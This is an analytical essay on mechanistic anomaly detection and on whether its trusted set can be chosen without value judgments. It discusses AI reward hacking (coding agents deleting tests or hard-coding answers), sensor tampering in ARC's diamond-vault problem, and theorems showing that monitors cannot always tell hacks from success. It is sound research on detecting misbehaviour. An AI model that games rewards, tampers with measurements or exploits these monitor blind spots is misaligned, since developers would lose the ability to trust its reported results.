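Both points seem correct about how a trusted set works, but the method still has the advantage of asking people for verdicts only where they can give them. In practice, people may have trustworthy data only for easy questions, so the detector in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* had to find anomalies among hard ones. For the vault, Christiano and colleagues suggest collecting cases in which a weak AI runs the building, so that people can follow everything it does and would easily notice any tampering. Developers can often judge such cases even when they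 have no account of value that covers harder ones.

The claim that mechanistic anomaly detection needs no model of value is reasonable if "model of value" means a general account of value and the detector works. If a single value judgment about an easy case also counts as a model of value, the claim is false unless people can choose the trusted set on factual grounds alone, for instance by including only cases in which nobody could have reached the camera.

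## Can a trusted set be chosen without judging value?

Whoever picks the trusted set decides what the detector will treat as normal. The argument below is that nobody can make this choice on factual grounds alone. ARC and Xu supply its parts but don't put them together, so this version is a reconstruction.

1. The detector flags departures from the trusted set.
2. Its flags pick out gaming only if the trusted set is nearly free of gaming.
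3. To know that the set is nearly free of gaming, someone has to tell gaming from success on the cases in it.
4. To tell gaming from success, that person has to know what the designers meant the reward to track.

Knowing what a reward was for means knowing which outcomes somebody wanted, which is an account of value in the broad sense. If all four premises hold, people need such an account before they can build the detector. Doing without trusted cases doesn't remove this need, because a no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards shows that a learner with no trusted information can't in general tell true rewards from false ones.

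The first premise is close to a definition, since in the basic method only the trusted cases determine what is normal. A detector might also look for some structure that all tampering shares, which would make it less dependent on the trusted set. The other three premises are easier to dispute.

### How clean the set has to be

The second premise doesn't require a perfectly clean set. ARC's tolerance rule works as long as bad reasons produce no more than a share ε of the behaviour on the trusted set. Keenan and colleagues tested their detector with trusted sets that contained some of the backdoored cases it was supposed to catch, and its performance declined only gradually with up to 5 percent contamination.

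The premise also applies separately to each kind of gaming. Suppose agents hard-coded the expected answers on 10 percent of the trusted jobs and deleted tests on 0.2 percent. With ε at 1 percent, the tolerance rule would accept hard-coding, because it is too common to leave out of the explanation, but would still flag test deletion.

But someone has to know that the share of gaming is below ε. Christiano, who wrote ARC's proposal, says that the share may be small "if we prepare our training set carefully", but he doesn't describe the preparation. Sampling would take less work than a full review. If a reviewer picks 300 trusted jobs at random and finds no gaming, the true share is probably below 1 percent, since a share of 1 percent would leave only a 5 percent chance of finding none. Xu used similar reasoning when he told Filan that, given a clean set of a million cases, an AI that misbehaved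 much more often than once in a million would already have done so, and people would have seen it.

This inference depends on the reviewer recognising gaming. If the reviewer overlooks half of it, the same 300 jobs support a weaker limit of 2 percent. If the reviewer can't recognise some kind of gaming at all, checking a million jobs reveals no more about it than checking 300. The tolerance reduces the amount of checking, but the reviewer still needs the same knowledge.

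### Trusting cases because of where they came from

People can sometimes know that a set is clean without inspecting anything in it. A shop that gets its banknotes directly from the central bank doesn't need to check each one for forgery. If the origin of a case can rule out gaming, the third premise is false.

Experimenters routinely choose trusted sets without judging value. ARC suggests a test in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Two sensors each monitor a different cell and report whether it is alive. A glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally, can set off one sensor and then, exactly 200 steps later, the other. Two separate gliders could produce the same readings by coincidence. In ARC's trusted set a single glider is always responsible, which the experimenters can guarantee because they control what enters the grid. Roger and colleagues had similar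 control over their simulated vault. Johnston and colleagues worked with language models that make systematic errors only when the prompt mentions Bob, so they could trust the prompts that mention Alice.

Outside the laboratory, nobody has this kind of control, so trust has to be based on some other fact about the cases, such as who produced them, when, how skillfully, or who was watching.

**Human authorship.** Erik Jenner suggests using action sequences that people wrote themselves and whose effects they understand. But people also game measures. A programmer whose pay depends on passing tests may write special code for the test inputs, and someone who knows how graders mark may write answers that sound more certain than the evidence allows. If the trusted set were made up of such demonstrations, gaming the measure would be one of the normal reasons for a high score. Human authorship is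 also evidence only about the actions. In the vault, a robber can swap the diamond while the system carries out a plan that a person wrote in good faith. Jenner's condition that people understand what their sequences do would help with this, but checking it means inspecting the cases.

**Age.** Code written before AI systems were rewarded for passing tests can't contain hacks that those systems learned from the reward. It can contain human hacks, since programmers had long been working to pass tests. For example, somebody may have disabled a failing test on the day of a release.

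The age of the code also doesn't determine how a current model processes it. A model might predict that an old program will pass because the program is correct, or because programs by that author usually pass. The detector needs a way to identify which reason is normal, and the file's date doesn't provide one. An earlier version of the model could serve as the reference instead, but that has its own problems.

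In his conversation with Filan, Xu asks how anyone would know that the clean set is clean if an AI always tries to make it look as if the diamond is there. He suggests starting with a randomly initialised policy, which has had no training. It can't act coherently enough to hack all the sensors, so if the diamond appears on camera, it is really there. One could then ask whether the diamond appears for the same reason when a more sophisticated policy is in charge. Xu calls this complicated and says he doesn't quite know what is going on there.

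The suggestion works only if the sensors are hard to fool. In another example, which Xu uses for a different purpose, a robber is coming and the system can pull five levers. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth switches on one sensor and the fifth switches on the other, whether or not the diamond is there. A system that tossed a coin for each lever would build the wall one time in eight, but it would switch on both sensors directly one time in four. Both sensors would report a diamond in 11 of the 32 combinations, and in seven of those there would be no wall.

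Gaming can also be easier than the task for coding agents. An agent can delete a test file with one command, but it has to understand the function to repair it. An agent's weakness is therefore evidence of honest work only when gaming takes more skill than doing the job.

**Close observation.** Jenner imagines a company staffed entirely by AI systems. Its owner wants it to make money without doing anything illegal or dubious, and a human auditor checks it regularly. People would monitor the company in great detail for a while, and the trusted set would be the cases in which they are sure that nobody tried to fool the auditor. Later, a detector would check whether a model predicts the auditor's approval for the same reasons as in those cases.

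Jenner accepts that even a detailed audit can't always determine what happened, and that the trusted cases would then have to come from simpler activities. The observers also have to decide what counts as an attempt to fool the auditor. Suppose the company delays paying its suppliers until the day after the audit, which makes its bank balance look healthier. Everyone can see the payment dates, but whether the delay was ordinary use of credit or a trick depends on what the audit was supposed to establish.

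The third premise is therefore too strong. Someone who seals a working camera in a locked room can know that nobody has tampered with it without looking at a single picture. But knowing an example's origin is reassuring only alongside some other fact, such as that the authors had no reason to please the evaluator or that the system was incapable of gaming. People can often establish such facts about incentives, access and skill without deciding whether any outcome was good, but they need to know what would count as gaming to tell who could have done it.

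### Correct verdicts and bad reasons

The fourth premise is ambiguous, because judging one case doesn't require a general account of value. For example, a company might reward an automated help desk for high customer ratings. When building the trusted set, a reviewer can include a case where the system fixed a login problem and leave out one where it gave a questionable refund, without deciding which refunds are acceptable.

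So the premise holds only for the cases in the trusted set. The argument supports the modest conclusion that someone has to know a high score and the wanted outcome went together in those cases, either because the cases are easy to judge or because of where they came from.

A reviewer who judges every outcome correctly can still end up with the wrong normal reason. Xu gives the example of an AI that always tries to make it look as if the diamond is there. On easy cases, the simplest way to do this may be to keep the diamond safe. Every trusted case then has a good outcome, but the AI's aim would explain a later case of tampering just as well. A better account of value wouldn't help, because the reviewer already judged the outcomes correctly.

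Xu replies to Filan that an explanation has to be more detailed than this. An AI's desire for the diamond to appear doesn't explain why a particular action made it appear. The explanation has to include the means, such as interfering with one sensor and then the other, and those means played almost no part in the trusted cases. He isn't sure how accurate this is. He thinks the problem is simpler for a model that only predicts, but that assuming a harmless predictor is often unrealistic.

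### Diverse enough to use, clean enough to trust

Leaving unclear cases out of the trusted set can cause false alarms. If the help desk's trusted set contains no refunds, the detector may flag every refund, including those that the policy allows. ARC describes the same problem for the vault. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, a clever defence against a robber may look as abnormal as tampering. If the set includes robberies, somebody has to be sure that none succeeded unnoticed.

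If the reasons do not overlap, the tolerance rule limits how many the detector can accept. Each accepted reason must account for a share of the trusted set greater than ε, so there must be fewer than 1/ε of them. That allows at most 99 reasons when ε is 1 percent and at most 19 when it is 5 percent. A more contaminated set needs a larger ε, so the detector can accept fewer legitimate ways of doing the job.

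Even a small share of difficult cases can make a trusted set dirty. Suppose that a tenth of the problems in the set were ambiguous and that agents hard-coded answers at the highest rates in *EvilGenie*, 44 percent on ambiguous problems and 2.1 percent on the others. Hard-coded answers would then make up about 6.3 percent of the set, and an ε large enough to cover them would allow at most 15 accepted reasons. This is only an illustration, but a detector presumably needs examples of good work most on difficult jobs.

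Jenner hopes that hard work can overcome the conflict in some settings. If people can verify with enough effort that no tampering occurred, they may be able to collect a trusted set so broad that flagging everything outside it would be acceptable. Xu described a gradual version to Filan. Developers would start with a list of the mechanisms that operated during training, inspect whatever the detector flagged as new, and add the harmless mechanisms to the list. Xu thinks this suits a world that doesn't change too fast and where the AI doesn't need to do things that people can't understand.

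New measuring equipment also requires new trusted cases. If the owner of the vault adds a sixth camera to the first five, the old set defines a safe diamond only in terms of those five, and Xu expects the AI to ignore the sixth. He suggests using the original five to confirm a new clean set that includes the sixth camera's pictures. This works if the changes are slow and people can still check what is in the vault after each one. If somebody replaced all the cameras at once, no old ones would be left to check the new ones against. Each step also relies on earlier verdicts, so a trick that fools the first five cameras could enter the set that defines "normal" for all six.

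### A parallel from medicine

Philosophers of medicine have a similar dispute about whether "normal" can be free of values, though ARC doesn't make the comparison itself. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, argues that it can. On his account, a part of the body functions normally if it makes its statistically typical contribution to survival and reproduction with at least typical efficiency. "Typical" means typical of a reference class, which is an age group of one sex of a species. A disease is an internal state that reduces some function below typical efficiency. Biologists can identify such a state without judging whether it is bad. Being short may reduce quality of life more than a minor allergy does, but only the allergy is a disease.

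Boorse also notes that medical writers often describe normal values as those of the average healthy person, not the average person. He considers this unfortunate for anyone hoping to define health statistically, because they would need to know who was healthy before calculating the average. Similarly, a developer who defines "normal" by the average honest job has to identify the honest jobs first.

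Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that the choice of reference class brings the problem back. If unusually heavy drinkers had a class of their own, a damaged liver could be normal for that class, and Boorse's theory would count a drinker with one as healthy. Boorse can't exclude the class by saying that heavy drinkers tend to be ill, because his theory is supposed to explain what being ill means. He describes a proper reference class as a natural class of organisms with a uniform functional design. Kingma finds that none of these terms excludes the wrong classes. Diseases occur in nature, some are very common, and people with a genetic syndrome can be remarkably uniform.

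Kingma compares Boorse's theory with a version that adds sexual orientation to the reference classes. Homosexuality is a disease under the original theory and healthy under the modified one, and she argues that no empirical fact determines which theory is right. She concludes that Boorse's analysis is value-free once someone has chosen the reference classes, but that choosing them requires a value judgment.

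Much the same seems true of a trusted set. Suppose a company keeps a separate set for its oldest software, whose programmers routinely disabled failing tests before a release. Relative to that set, disabling a test is normal. The detector can't reveal that this is a bad set to use, so someone has to object that the tests were there to catch faults.

Kingma expects Boorse to reply, as he did to a similar objection, that choosing wood over concrete for a house is evaluative but doesn't make the concepts of wood and concrete value-laden. She accepts the point, and a defender of anomaly detection could use it too, since "produced differently from these cases" is a factual description whatever the motive for choosing the cases. But developers want to find gaming, and a difference from the trusted cases is evidence of gaming only if those cases are suitable.

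Philosophers still disagree about Kingma's argument. *Health and Reference Classes* (2020) says her charge of circularity rests on excessive methodological demands. *Health as a Secondary Property* agrees with her that Boorse has no objective justification for his reference classes, but denies that this makes disease value-laden. A choice can be arbitrary without expressing a value. For example, a developer might use last March's jobs as the trusted set simply because those records survived. That choice involves no value judgement, but it gives no reason to think the jobs are clean.

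Some have looked for a factual test for picking out the right classes. One proposal is to accept a natural class only if its shared features don't reduce its members' prospects of survival and reproduction below the average for the species. Kingma (2012), in *A note on being healthy*, points out that women can expect to live longer than men in nearly all human societies, so the class of men might fail this test.

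Doctors appear to manage without such a test. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) argues that when they diagnose low bone density in children, they adjust the comparison group using what they already know about health and disease. This is a problem for Boorse, who wants a definition of disease that doesn't presuppose one, but less of a problem for a developer, who needs a detector that works and can use existing knowledge of easy cases to build it. *Justificatory explanations in machine learning* applies the dispute to design decisions in machine learning, using the example of when snoring should count as unhealthy.

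Boorse's theory also has difficulty with diseases that everyone has. If polluted air irritates everybody's lungs, irritated lungs are typical, so his original definition doesn't count them as diseased. He therefore proposes to count any environmentally caused limitation on a function as a disease, however common it is. He accepts that his theory still can't recognize a universal genetic disease. A developer could similarly use knowledge of causes to remove trusted cases in which a robber or a faulty camera had interfered. But if training had built a hack into the model and the hack operated on every trusted job, comparing new jobs with the trusted ones would not expose it.

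## Formal results on detecting false reward without trusted information

The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). In one of the paper's examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward.

Their model consists of a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and two rewards. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. A corruption function C_s turns this into the observed reward

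R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)).

The agent knows which state it is in but sees only R̂. C_s turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged where the sensor works. The model also applies when no sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent in a boat-racing game that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and losing every race. The designers wanted it to race, so the true reward in the lagoon was low although the game's score was high.

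An agent is measured by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects in t steps than the best agent that knew the true rewards from the start. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across all the worlds it might be in.

The theorem assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and that the agent can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. Let M be the set of possible worlds. Then for every policy π, starting state s₀ and time t,

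Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ max Reg(M, π′, s₀, t),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. However cleverly an agent learns, its worst case is at least half as bad as that of the worst possible agent.

### Two worlds with the same observations

The proof gives every world a mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward of each state is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function first undoes this reversal and then acts as before. The observed rewards are therefore the same in both worlds. A robot with two places to go is enough to illustrate this:

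| Place | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In world A, the sensor works and the owner wants the robot in the shower. In world B, the sensor is wrong in both places and the owner wants the robot to bake. If the robot spends k of its 100 steps in the shower, it earns k in world A and 100 − k in world B, so its regret is 100 − k in A and k in B. Dividing its time equally minimizes its worst-case regret, which is then 50. A robot that always stays in one place risks a regret of 100, so the factor of one half in the theorem is exact here.

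More experience doesn't help, because each visit produces the same observation in both worlds. Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, because the observed reward has no connection with the true one if corruption can take any form. They take the result as a reason to state exactly how the two rewards are assumed to be connected.

### Assumptions that escape the theorem

They first assume that some states are safe, meaning the designers have made sure the reward there is correct. They also assume that at most q of the remaining states are corrupt. Like the tolerance ε, q limits how much corruption there is but not where it occurs.

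An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward can still do badly. Everitt and colleagues construct a set of worlds in which at most two states are corrupt, the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and most states have a reasonable reward. With n states outside the safe set, the agent's average regret per step can approach 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 if n is 100. The agent visits every state, then stays in the one that looks best. But in another world with the same observations, that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward. Visiting the safe states doesn't help, because each visit reveals only that state's own reward.

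What does help is information about a state's reward that the agent can get from somewhere else. Someone in the kitchen might tell the robot what showering is worth. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. They prove that an agent can learn the whole true reward function, in a finite expected time, if for every state either

- a safe state provides information about its reward, or
- more than 2q states do.

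If at most q sources can be wrong and there are more than 2q sources, a majority vote gives the right answer. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and in each the agent receives reports that the first state's reward is 0 and the second's is 1. If those reports were false, both states would have to be corrupt, so the agent can believe them. An ordinary learner sees only a 0 in the first state and a 1 in the second, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1.

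A supervisor's careful evaluation, given while the agent is back in the laboratory, could be information of this kind. It resembles a trusted set, but the result also shows why a trusted set isn't sufficient by itself: something has to connect the trusted cases to the others. In mechanistic anomaly detection, comparing mechanisms is supposed to connect them. The theorem shows that some assumption about this connection is necessary, but it gives no reason to believe that comparing mechanisms works.

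Occasional errors are easier to deal with than systematic ones. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies a learner when an adversary corrupts only some of its reward readings. If the adversary corrupts fewer than half the readings for each state and action, and the rewards have no other noise, the median reading is the true reward. Taking the median wouldn't expose a hard-coded answer that passes the same test every time, because all the readings would be false. The paper also constructs two worlds where, even with only occasional corruption, a learner can't distinguish the noisy readings, although the best achievable results differ.

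An agent can also limit the damage from false rewards without learning which rewards are false. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that picks at random among states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and well-rewarded states are plentiful, it loses at most about 0.06 in reward per step on average.

### Whether a view of the internals helps

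A detector can read a neural network's weights and activations, which the agent in the theorem can't do. The detector may well discover facts that people lack, such as whether the diamond in the vault is real, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

But the theorem's agent already knows exactly which state it is in. A robot that knows it is in the shower still can't tell whether its owner wants it there. The mirror worlds differ only in which states are good, so a more accurate view of the state wouldn't help the agent tell which states are good.

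Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, extend the impossibility result to monitors with access to a model's internals. They study language models trained on rewards from an automated check, such as a set of tests, which accepts or rejects each answer. They assume the check accepts every correct answer but also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. The monitor has access to the complete training record, including the prompts, the answers, the check's verdicts, the model's parameters and the gradients used to update them. It could also compute the model's activations from the parameters and prompts.

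Their proof starts from any labelling of the accepted answers as correct or hacked and reverses every label. Training depends only on the check's verdicts, which stay the same. With the same random choices, the two runs therefore produce the same answers, updates and final weights. A monitor must reach the same conclusion in both, and for any given answer it will be wrong in one of them. Moya and colleagues draw three conclusions:

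- No monitor limited to this record can distinguish a run with hacks from one in which every accepted answer is correct. Its detection rate in one equals its false-alarm rate in the other.
- Even if the monitor knows that hacks exist, for every accepted answer there is a possible labelling under which it errs with a probability of at least one half.
- No method limited to this record can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct answers.

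*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses the economics of incentives to argue that hacking is inevitable whenever an evaluation measures fewer dimensions than the true objective has. If that is right, developers can assume that hacks exist, but they still won't know which answers are hacks.

These results concern guarantees over all possible labellings. Moya and colleagues point out that a monitor may succeed on a particular task, and that knowledge of what the task requires can rule out the reversed labels. For example, someone who asks for a sum can rule out a labelling in which only wrong totals count as correct.

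An experiment by Moya and colleagues suggests that even a small amount of such knowledge can help a lot. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the check looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest, so the model could pass the check by copying the hint instead of following the rules. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the check accepted 99.4 percent of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. Moya and colleagues then added a correction based on audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really right, information that the training record lacks. With this correction, 97.2 percent of answers were correct when they audited every accepted answer during training, and 95.2 percent when they audited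 a quarter. However, this was a toy task with perfect auditors.

### Exchanging the labels

A shorter argument applies to any trained network, however it was trained. This argument is new and unpublished, and the most similar published argument is the reversal in Moya and colleagues' proof.

1. Suppose a network gets high scores through two mechanisms, one intended by its designers and the other a form of gaming.
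2. A procedure reads the network's weights and names one of the mechanisms as gaming.
3. Now exchange the labels "intended" and "gaming". No weight changes.
4. The procedure therefore names the same mechanism as before, and it is wrong under one of the two labellings.

The exchange can correspond to a real difference in what designers intend. Suppose a coding agent passes tests sometimes by repairing the program and sometimes by editing the tests. A company that wants working software intends the repairs. A researcher collecting examples of cheating intends the edits, so an honest repair gets full reward but adds nothing to the collection. If both reward passing tests, they could train identical networks.

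A procedure can choose between the labels if gaming and success differ in structure in some known way, for instance if gaming always involves a model of the sensors. Otherwise, it needs a trusted set. If the company supplies some jobs on which it knows that the agent repaired the program, the procedure can label the mechanism at work on those jobs "intended".

A language model trained on human writing has probably learned what people call cheating, so a procedure could look for that concept in the weights. This might work well for the company, but it would give the researcher the wrong answer, because it assumes that the model's concept agrees with what the designers want. The account of value would then come from the people who wrote the training text.

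The formal definition of reward gaming has the same symmetry. Swapping the two reward functions does not change whether the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues admit this is counter-intuitive, since they wanted to distinguish a proxy from the true reward. The definition identifies a disagreement between the two functions, but someone has to specify which is the true reward.

Access to the internals can still greatly reduce how much people have to judge. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label a thousand passed jobs as good or bad. If an analysis shows that only two mechanisms produced them, and each mechanism is either always good or always bad, only four labellings remain. A reviewer could then label all thousand by judging one job from each mechanism. This seems to be the best case for the method.

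It does require a reliable way to divide a network's behaviour into mechanisms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports an experiment with a tiny network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is true. Many incompatible explanations of the network passed even strict causal tests. Some involved different algorithms, and others placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If the same is true of large models, analysts using equally strict tests might group the thousand jobs differently, and a verdict on one job would then extend to different jobs depending on the grouping.

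### A reference policy in place of a trusted set

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves an impossibility result for learned world models that parallels Skalse and colleagues' result for reward functions. Like the vault's predictor, these models predict the consequences of actions. For reward functions, a useful proxy that is safe to optimise can exist when the set of policies is finite. The paper finds no such guarantee for world models.

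In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan consider Skalse and colleagues' definition too restrictive and replace it with one that refers to some existing way of behaving, called the reference policy, π₀. In their traffic simulation, the aim is to reduce total commuting time, and π₀ imitates human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally.

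To state this exactly, let R be the true reward, R̂ the proxy, and J(π, R) the average reward per step that policy π earns under R, with later steps counting for less. Let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of R and R̂ over the states and actions that π₀ visits. The proxy is r-correlated if, averaged over those same states and actions,

E[ (R̂ − J(π₀, R̂))/σ̂ × (R − J(π₀, R))/σ ] = r, with r > 0.

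Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than π₀, that is, when J(π, R) < J(π₀, R). In the simulation, self-driving cars that maximised average speed blocked the on-ramps to a highway, so traffic on the highway moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The correlation can fail in this way because the new policy reaches situations that π₀ rarely reached. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the change with the χ² divergence, which grows quickly when π spends much of its time in states and actions that were rare under π₀. As long as π avoids everything that π₀ never did at all,

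(J(π, R) − J(π₀, R))/σ ≥ (1/r) × [ (J(π, R̂) − J(π₀, R̂))/σ̂ − √((1 − r²)χ²) ].

The left side is the gain in true reward, which nobody can observe. The right side increases with the gain in the proxy and decreases with the new policy's distance from π₀. If the right side is positive, the true reward has risen.

Suppose the new policy raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations and χ² is 1. If r is 0.8, the true reward has risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If r is 0.3, the bound is −0.18, so the true reward may have fallen. The two cases have the same proxy and policies and differ only in r, which can't be calculated without the true reward.

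The sign of r matters even more. If the true reward were 1 − R, as in the mirror world, the correlation would be −r, and every guaranteed gain would become a loss of the same size. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude this case by requiring r to be positive, because a reward negatively correlated with the true one was never a reasonable proxy. That seems right as a definition, but anyone who applies the bound must already believe that high scores usually went with good outcomes under π₀, and data about the proxy alone cannot support this belief.

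Given that belief, the approach can work well. In the traffic simulation, where the true reward is negative, the reference policy π₀ scored −2,280. Optimising average speed without a penalty lowered the score to −57,380. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised departures from the states and actions that π₀ visited, the score rose to −1,150, not far from the −930 of a policy trained on the true reward. That result is for the penalty strength that worked best, and choosing it required measuring the true reward.

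*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a related guarantee that relies on feedback for information about value. It uses the feedback to correct a proxy reward, and proves that the best policy under the corrected proxy earns at least as much true reward as a reference policy. If only those two policies are compared, the corrected proxy and the true reward are unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

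All these comparisons depend on the reference policy being acceptable. Moya and colleagues show that if the KL divergence (another measure of how much two policies differ) between a policy and its reference is K, their rates of hacking differ by at most √(K/2). If the reference hacks in 10 percent of its answers and K is 0.02, this guarantees only that the new policy's rate is between 0 and 20 percent. Keeping a policy close to its reference can also increase hacking. In another of their examples, a policy has come to favour a correct answer over a hack more strongly than its reference does, so a penalty that restores the reference's balance between the two makes the hack more frequent.

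## How experiments obtain trusted sets and what detectors then achieve

In the main detector experiments, researchers built or modified the tasks themselves, so they could supply both the clean trusted cases and the ground truth for grading the detectors.

### Four datasets with tampered measurements

The vault written in Python is one of four datasets that Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research published in 2023. Each case consists of a text and several yes-or-no measurements. On trusted cases, the measurements always agree with the ground truth. The untrusted cases include some where every measurement is positive, which are called real positives if the wanted outcome occurred and fake positives if it didn't. The AUROC here measures only how well a detector separates fake positives from real ones, so spotting failures that the measurements already reveal doesn't raise its score.

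For the vault, Roger and colleagues wrote 105 templates for what the protector and the robber can do. They classed 29 as easy and 76 as hard, choosing the easy ones so that the measurements are never positive when the diamond is gone. Trusted cases use only easy templates, while untrusted cases use both kinds. The ground truth is whether a Diamond object is in the list after the code has run. The 5,000 trusted cases didn't need individual inspection, but someone who understood the tricks had to sort the templates.

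They also removed cases before grading in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without the diamond. These cases made up half of the data they generated. A detector of unusual mechanisms might reasonably flag some of them even though the outcome was good, so removing them probably makes the test easier than real use.

GPT-4 wrote the stories in the second dataset, in which an AI system has to earn a certain profit by a deadline and describes its plan. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions. The ground truth is GPT-4's answer to whether the account would really contain the money. The trusted stories use simple language and a narrow range of prompts. In the untrusted stories, the system may earn real money by hacking or identity theft, which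 superficially resembles tampering, or it may forge the bank's website and earn nothing.

In the third dataset, a language model rewrites a passage by following a list of conditional rules. One rule might be to add joy, predictions and a reference to a film if the passage contains an example. The task is to determine whether the last rule's condition is true. GPT-4 supplies the ground truth by judging the condition directly, while the measurements only check the rewritten passage for the three additions. Other rules can add similar material and make all three measurements positive even when the condition is false. Roger and colleagues kept the 15 most similar additions out of the trusted set.

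The fourth dataset is the closest to ordinary programming. The measurements are the results of five to ten tests, and a fake positive is a wrong function that passes all of them. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first will pass if the tests only try 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The trusted set contains functions of at most four lines. Short functions can be wrong too, so Roger and colleagues removed every incorrect one that passed any of its tests. They identified these using a reference solution for each problem, either from an existing collection or from GPT-4, whose solutions they believe to be wrong less than 5 percent of the time. A developer without reference solutions wouldn't know which short functions to remove.

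### Learning the outcome instead of the measurements

On the trusted set, "the diamond is in the vault" and "all the measurements are positive" are either both true or both false. The simplest approach Roger and colleagues tried is to fine-tune a language model on those cases and hope that it learns the first and not the second. Their other techniques also use the untrusted cases. Most of those techniques first fine-tune a model to predict all the measurements, including the tampered ones, and then fit a probe, which computes a score as a weighted sum of the model's activations.

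One technique erases information about the measurements before fitting the probe. Let d be the average activation vector over untrusted cases with all measurements positive, minus the average over the other untrusted cases. Let n be d scaled to length 1. Each activation vector z then becomes

z′ = z − (z · n)n,

which removes the part of z that points along d. No weighted sum of the numbers in z′ can now predict whether an untrusted case has all its measurements positive. A probe fitted to the trusted set has to find some other direction that separates good cases from bad ones, and with luck that direction represents the diamond.

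"Dirtiness probing" is the technique most like anomaly detection. It trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, without information about which untrusted positives are fake. It works if the fake positives differ more from the trusted ones than the real untrusted positives do. Another probe learns to recognise cases whose measurements disagree, since failed tampering may cause such disagreement. Exclusion fine-tuning changes the model's own training. It leaves some untrusted cases out of the training for the overall prediction, so that the model is less likely to associate that prediction with signs of tampering.

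For comparison, Roger and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden ground-truth labels. The probes' performance is a ceiling that a detector without those labels might approach.

| Dataset | AUROC for predicting whether all measurements are positive | Success at detecting fake positives |
|---|---|---|
| Vault | 0.93 | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | 0.91 | The three main probing techniques beat the baselines; exclusion fine-tuning did poorly |
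| Rewritten passages | 0.75 | Two kinds of probe beat the baselines but stayed below the ceiling |
| Functions | 0.80 | No technique beat the simple baselines |

The numbers in the table measure how well the models predicted the measurements, which most of the techniques depend on. They don't measure how well the techniques detected tampering. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how well detection worked on the vault. They write in one passage that no technique came close to the ceiling, but in two others that the best techniques nearly matched it.

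On the stories, probes fitted to the trusted set had AUROCs well below 0.5, which means they rated fake successes as more trustworthy than real ones, even though the trusted set was clean. Roger and colleagues conclude that some feature separating the two kinds of success runs opposite to what probes naturally learn from the trusted set, but they don't identify it. One possible explanation is that a well-forged website is more likely to satisfy an auditor than an ambitious business plan is to earn a billion dollars in two years. A probe that had learned to predict the auditor's findings would then rate the forgeries highest.

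The function results are hard to interpret because the models predicted the tests poorly and even the probes trained on the ground truth did badly. Roger and colleagues can't tell whether their failures on the functions and the rewritten passages come from weak techniques or unrealistic data. They also used the ground truth to choose which techniques to present in the main text, which a developer without it couldn't do, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the methods work.

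### Distance from the trusted cases

An outlier score needs only trusted cases. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, led by researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI, tests such a score on models with a planted flaw. The researchers fine-tuned language models on twelve kinds of yes-or-no question, training them to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. Under Bob's rules, the first digit of a sum should be one higher than it is, and a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

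The trusted set contains the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name on them. The detector must distinguish Bob's questions from Alice's among the hardest quarter. An arithmetic question counts as harder if the smaller of its two numbers is larger. Both groups of test questions are harder than anything in the trusted set, so a detector that flagged every difficult question would score no better than chance.

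The readouts behind the detector's bell curve come from probes, one per layer, that the researchers fit using the correct answers to the easy questions. If x is a question's list of readouts, μ is the average list on the trusted set and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the readouts vary and how they vary together, the suspicion score is the Mahalanobis distance

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

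Suppose there are only two layers. On trusted questions, each layer's readout has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two readouts have a correlation of 0.9. A new question with readouts of 2 and 2 is about 2.1 units from the centre by this measure. One with readouts of 2 and −2 is about 8.9 units away, although both are the same straight-line distance from the centre. The second question is suspicious because its two readouts disagree, while on trusted questions they almost always agree.

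With the best kind of probe, the AUROC averaged 0.94 over eleven tasks (the paper's abstract gives 0.95). It was almost perfect on the five arithmetic tasks and averaged 0.88 on the other six, with a low of 0.78 on science questions. The average excludes the twelfth task, on city populations, because all its easy questions had the same answer.

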